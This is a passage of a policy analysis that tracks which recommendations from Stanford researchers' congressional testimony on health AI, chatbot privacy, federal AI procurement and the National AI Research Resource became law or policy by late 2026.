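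Mello's written statement also drew on her team's reviews at Stanford, which usually led to better monitoring and training and in most cases didn't stop a tool from going into use. But she had acknowledged to the Senate that Stanford has far more money and expertise than most hospitals. For a small rural hospital, her plan depends on Congress approving the payment request as well as requiring the vetting. If Congress required vetting without paying for it, the critics would probably be right.

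### What the government did about health AI

Before Mello's Senate appearance, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) had adopted a rule that Medicare Advantage plans must consider each patient's circumstances and have a medical professional review denials. It had then sent the plans a memo on algorithms. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reported that Mello was "heartened" by the memo but wanted CMS to explain what counted as proper use. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted CMS to go further and ban AI in these plans until the agency could verify that the algorithms followed Medicare's coverage rules (Senator Warren's office, 2024).

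CMS proposed further guardrails for AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 and dropped them in April 2025. In January 2026 it launched WISeR, a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should cover certain services. Mello had criticized the plan at the House hearing because health care organizations would make more money by denying care. She also said no public information showed how AI affected coverage decisions. CMS requires human review in WISeR, a safeguard she had asked the agency to define.

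Mello's vetting proposal made some progress outside government. Two weeks after the House hearing, the Joint Commission, which inspects hospitals for Medicare certification, issued guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. Mello had told the House that the commission was already working on the idea. The guidance is voluntary, but she wanted a legal requirement.

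The Health Tech Investment Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, was already pending when Mello testified to the House. It would create separate Medicare payments for AI services that use FDA-cleared devices. This would meet only part of her request on payment, because most health care AI tools have no FDA clearance.

The FDA's approach was still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. In October, Mello and 15 Stanford colleagues responded to the agency's request for feedback on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. This let her advise the regulator more directly than she could at a hearing, but the FDA can't change the statute it operates under.

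### Altman on drug discovery

Altman, a physician who develops AI for medicine, was more optimistic than Mello when he testified to the Senate health committee a month after she testified to the House. In *AI's Potential to Deliver Better Patient Care and Accelerate Drug Discovery*, Altman (2025) said that hospitals were rapidly adopting note-taking tools, which reduced after-hours paperwork and let doctors pay more attention to patients. Mello had said that time savings from AI were often modest because people have to check the output. Both could be right, since a doctor may find a visit less tiring but still not have time to see another patient.

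Altman and Mello both recommended vetting and cited the same published account of Stanford's process. But Altman advised every health care organization to do it, while Mello wanted the law to require it.

Altman's four requests to Congress were about drug discovery. He wanted incentives for hospitals across the country to share patient data with identifying details removed. Citing a study he co-wrote in 2020, he said that more than half of clinical AI systems were trained on data from just New York, Massachusetts and California. The figure was old by 2025, but the worry behind it is sound, because a model trained on patients in three states may do worse elsewhere.

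The public computing power he called for resembles the NAIRR. He also wanted the FDA to gain the expertise to judge drugs developed with AI, partly through partnerships with universities, and he disclosed that he helps lead one such partnership, which the FDA supports. He asked for programs that teach biologists to check AI predictions and computer scientists to understand drug development.

Altman said people often asked him whether AI had discovered a new drug yet. He thought they should instead ask whether companies were using AI well to speed up the work, and he believed they were. That's a fair point, since drug development has many stages. But senators deciding whether to spend public money have good reason to ask about approved drugs, because faster early research does little for patients if the drugs still fail in trials.

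The health committee returned to his first subject in March 2026 with a hearing on using data to improve care. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) submitted a statement for it. This second hearing shows continued interest in health data but gives hospitals no new incentive to share it. On FDA expertise, Mello had warned the House that cuts to the federal workforce were making it harder for the agency to oversee AI.

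### King on chatbot privacy

King's evidence came from her study of the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies trained on consumers' chats by default, and at least two didn't appear to let customers opt out. Half appeared to keep chats indefinitely. Only one said explicitly that it tried to remove personal information before training. The companies didn't train on business customers' chats.

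King and her co-authors studied what companies tell customers and couldn't verify what the companies' systems do, including whether all six separated chats from customers' accounts before training. But vague policies are a problem in themselves, because customers can't consent to a practice that the company hasn't explained.

King was concerned about training because language models can memorize text and later repeat it word for word. Researchers had shown this with text from the public web, and she argued that it would do more harm with chats, in which people discuss their health and state of mind. American medical privacy law covers what patients tell their doctors, but it doesn't extend to what they tell a general-purpose chatbot.

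King first asked Congress to require privacy and safety in the design of chatbots, possibly with limits on how long and how often people can chat. Second, she asked for less personal data in training. Companies would need a customer's agreement before training on their chats. They would also have to remove personal details and, by default, leave out whole conversations about subjects such as health. Third, she asked that companies publish standardized safety figures, including users' own reports of harm, and give vetted researchers access to training data.

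On the second request, King conceded that removing personal data from huge training sets could be difficult and expensive, though "theoretically not impossible". The paper she cited for this, by Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues, also found that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorize other people's, which strengthens the case for keeping such data out from the start. Her third request conflicts slightly with the second, because any researcher who sees the training data could see private conversations. Vetting reduces that risk, and without outside access the public would have to rely on the companies' own claims.

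### What the government did about chatbots

Much of the federal activity on chatbots came before King testified on November 18, 2025. That September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies to explain how they make money from users' attention, handle personal information and measure harm to children. These topics overlap with all three of King's requests. The FTC had also acted against health apps for sharing customers' data, including a $7.8 million case against the therapy service BetterHelp in 2023. King told the House subcommittee that such practices had persisted.

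Committee staff cited the FTC inquiry in their briefing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025). They didn't cite King's study, although it had come out a month earlier, and relied heavily on a *Forbes* article in their privacy section. They also listed changes that companies had made or planned after lawsuits and news reports. Character.AI was about to ban users under 18, and OpenAI had let parents control whether ChatGPT trained on their teenagers' chats. Staff thought it unclear whether these steps would protect people.

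In *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues*, LaCasse saw "ample room" for bipartisan legislation in the members' questions. Three weeks before the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The bill, which was pending when King testified, concerns who may use a chatbot more than what companies do with the conversations.

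A general privacy law would come closer to King's second request, but neither of the House committee's attempts, in 2022 and 2024, reached a floor vote. States had done more, and King pointed to California, which had just required operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. She wanted Congress to go further and count harm as users experienced it.

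## Which of Ho's and Li's recommendations became law or policy?

Most of what Daniel Ho and Fei-Fei Li asked for in 2023 now exists in some form, but nearly all of it is executive policy, which a president or an agency can withdraw. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to have Chief AI Officers. Companies that sell language models to the government must give it some of the information Li wanted. The NAIRR, the shared research resource that both witnesses wanted, now operates as a National Science Foundation (NSF) program. In June 2026, a House committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. The AI Training Act, which both witnesses praised, was already law when they testified.

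A policy can match a recommendation without having resulted from it. Testimony deserves credit for a policy only if the idea wasn't already moving toward adoption before the hearing and something on the record connects the two, such as a citation, a sponsor's account or a provision in the witness's own terms. Timing alone is weak evidence, because committees choose their witnesses and may pick people who share their views. When he opened Li's hearing, for example, Chairman Peters said that the standards the government sets for the AI it buys would shape how companies develop it, which was also Li's main argument.

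### Chief AI Officers

In a footnote, Ho credited this idea to NAIAC, an advisory committee he served on. A December 2020 executive order had already required agencies to name an official responsible for AI, though without that title or much authority.

Two months after Ho's hearing, Peters and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would have required a Chief AI Officer in each agency. HSGAC approved it that same month, before Li praised it in September. It lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a different bill, also called the AI LEAD Act, on companies' liability for harmful AI products.

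The executive branch moved faster than Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told OMB to require agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, gave agencies 60 days to name them. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person knew enough about AI. Each agency was therefore left to settle the question Gerald Connolly had asked Ho in December 2023.

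President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but OMB's replacement memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, told each agency to keep or appoint a chief AI officer. The White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", which is close to the screwdriver salesman James Lankford had warned about. They also oversee the safeguards for high-impact uses of AI and can waive them, and their job of promoting AI gives them a reason to grant waivers generously.

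The 2025 memorandum also dropped the requirement to let people opt out of AI, which Ho had criticized before it was final. But the new administration was broadly cutting its predecessor's rules and could have cut this one without Ho's advice.

Ho may well have helped bring about the Chief AI Officers, but more plausibly through NAIAC, which advised the White House, than through the hearing. The AI LEAD Act is more closely connected to his testimony, since Senator Peters heard Ho in May and put the request in a bill in July. But Peters could also have gotten the idea from NAIAC's report.

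### Training for the people who buy AI

President Biden signed the AI Training Act in October 2022, seven months before Ho's hearing. Peters had sponsored it with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. The act requires OMB to provide AI training for officials who buy technology and manage contracts.

Li told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that HAI had designed a program to meet this requirement for the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, in partnership with OMB. The GSA counted about 4,800 participants from 78 agencies in its 2023 training series. HAI was helping to carry out a law Congress had passed, which gave Li direct knowledge of the program and a reason to speak well of it.

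OMB's memoranda also encourage training for the staff who use AI, as Ho had asked, but without the force of the 2022 act.

### What vendors have to disclose

OMB was going to write rules for AI contracts regardless of what Li recommended, because the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, already required it to make contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data.

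OMB issued its first full memorandum on AI purchasing, M-24-18, in the autumn of 2024. Its replacement, M-25-22 of April 2025, put more weight on competition and on buying American AI. It also barred vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers large language models and implements Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

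Li had asked vendors to disclose four things:

- **How the system works.** The 2024 memorandum sought documentation for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The December 2025 one asks every language model vendor for a model card, system card or data card. These are short technical summaries of a model, the product built on it or its data.
- **How the vendor designed, collected and labeled its data.** This is the weakest match. The 2024 memorandum sought information about training data for higher-risk systems. Under the December 2025 rules, a vendor can supply a model card that says little about who labeled the data or how.
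- **What risks the system poses.** A good model card covers known risks, and vendors must also supply a policy on acceptable use. But the order behind the rule is concerned with political bias, a narrower subject than Li's examples of unfair credit scores and leaked medical records.
- **How the government can evaluate it.** The April 2025 memorandum comes closest here, because it tells agencies to write contracts that let them regularly test and monitor what they buy.

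Li's footnote for this list cites *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, the 2018 paper that proposed model cards, and seven years later OMB asked for model cards by name. Li's testimony may have influenced that request, but most large developers were already publishing model cards by then, so OMB could have asked for them without having heard of the testimony.

Congress came closest to acting with the PREPARED for AI Act, which Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced in June 2024. It would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying it and to include contract terms on data ownership, civil rights and incident reporting. It would also have given Chief AI Officers a basis in law. HSGAC approved the bill that July, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Peters had presided over both Ho's and Li's hearings, and the bill included a request from each, so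 it is the bill their testimony is most likely to have helped shape. However, he had been working on federal AI purchasing before either of them testified.

### Technical staff and AI inventories

Biden's October 2023 order started a hiring drive for AI specialists, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. The government then lost much of its technical capacity. In January 2025 Trump turned the US Digital Service, which Ho had wanted to build on, into the US DOGE Service, the base of his cost-cutting campaign. Twenty-one of its staff resigned together in February. Days later, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its team of software developers and designers.

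In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms with the help of private companies. This looks much like the new routes into government that Ho had asked for, but short terms don't solve the retention problem he had also raised. Federal employee groups said Trump's plan to freeze most federal pay in 2027 would worsen recruitment and retention, *Government Executive* reported in August 2026.

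A 2020 law required the staffing forecast that Ho complained about, as well as a list of the skills that AI work requires. The personnel office published the list in July 2023. An agency can use such a list to decide whom to look for, but not to work out how many people it needs.

Inventories of AI use have improved more clearly. Agencies listed about 700 uses in 2023 and more than 1,700 in December 2024, when 37 agencies reported. Some of that growth is new AI and some is better reporting, but the totals don't show how much of each. Inventories are one of the few items here with a basis in statute, because the 2022 act made agencies keep them for five years. Ho's figures gave officials a public reason to enforce that existing law.

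### Ho's later requests

In December 2023 Ho also requested a mandatory system for reporting harm and money for the new AI Safety Institute. The ten AI bills that the House Science Committee approved on June 25, 2026, included weaker versions of both.

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would create a national database of AI failures and vulnerabilities. Reporting would be voluntary, so companies could still withhold the most embarrassing cases. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) compared the plan to the government's existing database of cybersecurity flaws, one of the two models Ho had mentioned. The similarity is in the design, and she didn't credit Ho.

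Another of the ten bills would permanently establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the safety institute's successor, in law. Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's authorized funding to $100 million, then withdrew it. The READ AI Models Act, which passed 35 to 0, would create standard templates for documenting AI models. The templates would help with the disclosures Li listed, but they too would be voluntary.

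### How the NAIRR came about

HAI's influence is clearest in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and most of it came before the 2023 hearings. In March 2020, Li and John Etchemendy, then HAI's other co-director, called for a "national research cloud" for universities. More than 20 universities backed the idea. That spring, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to study AI and defense, recommended a NAIRR pilot. HAI was an early advocate of the idea but not its only source.

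Congress first created a task force to plan the resource, in the defense bill for 2021, which became law over Trump's veto. Li joined the task force in June 2021. That October, HAI published its blueprint, written by Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan. So three of HAI's six congressional witnesses had worked on the project before they testified in 2023 or later.

The task force delivered its plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. When Ho endorsed the NAIRR that May, he cited this plan and the blueprint he had co-written in a footnote. Ho and Li had both helped develop the federal plan they supported before the senators.

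Biden's October 2023 order told NSF to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, as MeriTalk reported, and NSF did so in January 2024. The order came six weeks after Li's testimony, but the task force had published its plan nine months before the order, and that plan is enough to explain the pilot without her testimony. Companies and other federal agencies supply much of what the pilot offers researchers.

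The CREATE AI Act's sponsors had introduced it in both chambers by July 2023, so Li was endorsing an existing bill. The committee she addressed had no authority over the bill, because the Senate had sent it to the Commerce Committee. Peters sat on both committees, so her testimony could have had a limited influence on the bill through him.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee followed in September, leaving it ready for votes in both chambers, according to Axios (2024). Neither chamber passed it before the session ended. Obernolte reintroduced it in the House in March 2025, and two senators from each party reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2026, FedScoop reported.

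The House Science Committee approved the new version 29 to 0 in the June session. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) rewrites the bill as an amendment to the 2020 law that set up the task force. Members also added a requirement that the NAIRR's different computers and datasets work together.

At the start of September, the committee vote was still the last action listed in LegiScan's public record of the bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). In mid-September, the House left Washington until after the November elections, despite calls to pass AI legislation first, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). The bill will lapse a second time unless both chambers pass it by early January 2027.

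Supporters could also try to pass the NAIRR as part of the annual defense bill, which is how the task force became law. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but with less Democratic support than usual because of its price and the war in Iran (Bullis, 2026, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing that version with a separate one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Any NAIRR provision would have to survive negotiations between the two. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) also included the NAIRR in a draft of a much broader AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, but this ties it to harder arguments about regulating AI companies.

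### Does the NAIRR still need a law?

NSF has continued the National AI Research Resource pilot without legislation. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of the agency's infrastructure. In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center with the University of Texas at Austin. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years.

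This weakens the argument that researchers will lose the NAIRR unless Congress acts. Supporters reply that a pilot isn't the full resource. Lofgren wants to move to "full programmatic implementation". MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that backs the bill, stressed in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that the bill would make the NAIRR permanent. A law would make it harder for a future NSF director to close the program, but it wouldn't guarantee the program's budget, which Congress decides separately each year.

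The budget matters more than the legal status. The operations center costs $7 million a year, while the task force's plan came to more than $430 million a year. The comparison isn't exact, because the center coordinates computers that others pay for, but it shows roughly how far the present program is from the one Li helped design.

Cost is also the best reason to hesitate over shared computers. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's science adviser told Congress in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. When total funding is shrinking, money for shared computers may come out of grants for the scientists who would use them. Supporters can fairly answer that sharing is cheaper than having every university buy its own processors,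 but that doesn't settle how much Congress should buy.

The research institutes AI Now and Data & Society raised a different objection in 2021, telling the task force that a public resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was meant to balance. NSF counts its more than 25 private partners among the program's strengths. Putting two university computing centers in charge of operations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers who learn on one company's systems tend to keep using them.

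Li's larger "moonshot" proposal partly resembles the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers to scientific problems. The administration took up the proposal's national laboratory component but planned to spend less on research overall.

### Status of each request

| Request | Already under way before the hearing? | Result by late 2026 | Legal basis | Link to the testimony |
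|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officers (Ho) | Yes, in NAIAC's report | Required since 2024 and kept in 2025 | OMB memorandum | Plausible, but more likely through NAIAC |
| AI training for buyers (both) | Yes, law since 2022 | Training delivered, partly by HAI | Statute | None |
| Vendor disclosure (Li) | Yes, Congress ordered contract rules in 2022 | Partly adopted, mainly for language models | OMB memoranda | Similar terms, no citation |
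| New routes for technical staff (Ho) | Yes, through the US Digital Service | Hiring drive, then cuts, then the US Tech Force | Executive policy | None on record |
| Mandatory harm reporting (Ho) | Yes, in other industries | House committee approved a voluntary version | Bill | Similar design, no citation |
| A working NAIRR (both) | Yes, task force plan of January 2023 | Pilot since 2024, operations center since 2026 | NSF program | Strong link to HAI's earlier work, weak link to the hearings |
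| CREATE AI Act (Li) | Yes, introduced by July 2023 | House committee approved it 29 to 0 | Bill | Endorsement of an existing bill |
| Research "moonshot" (Li) | Partly, in earlier NAIRR plans | Genesis Mission, but lower research funding planned | Executive order | None on record |
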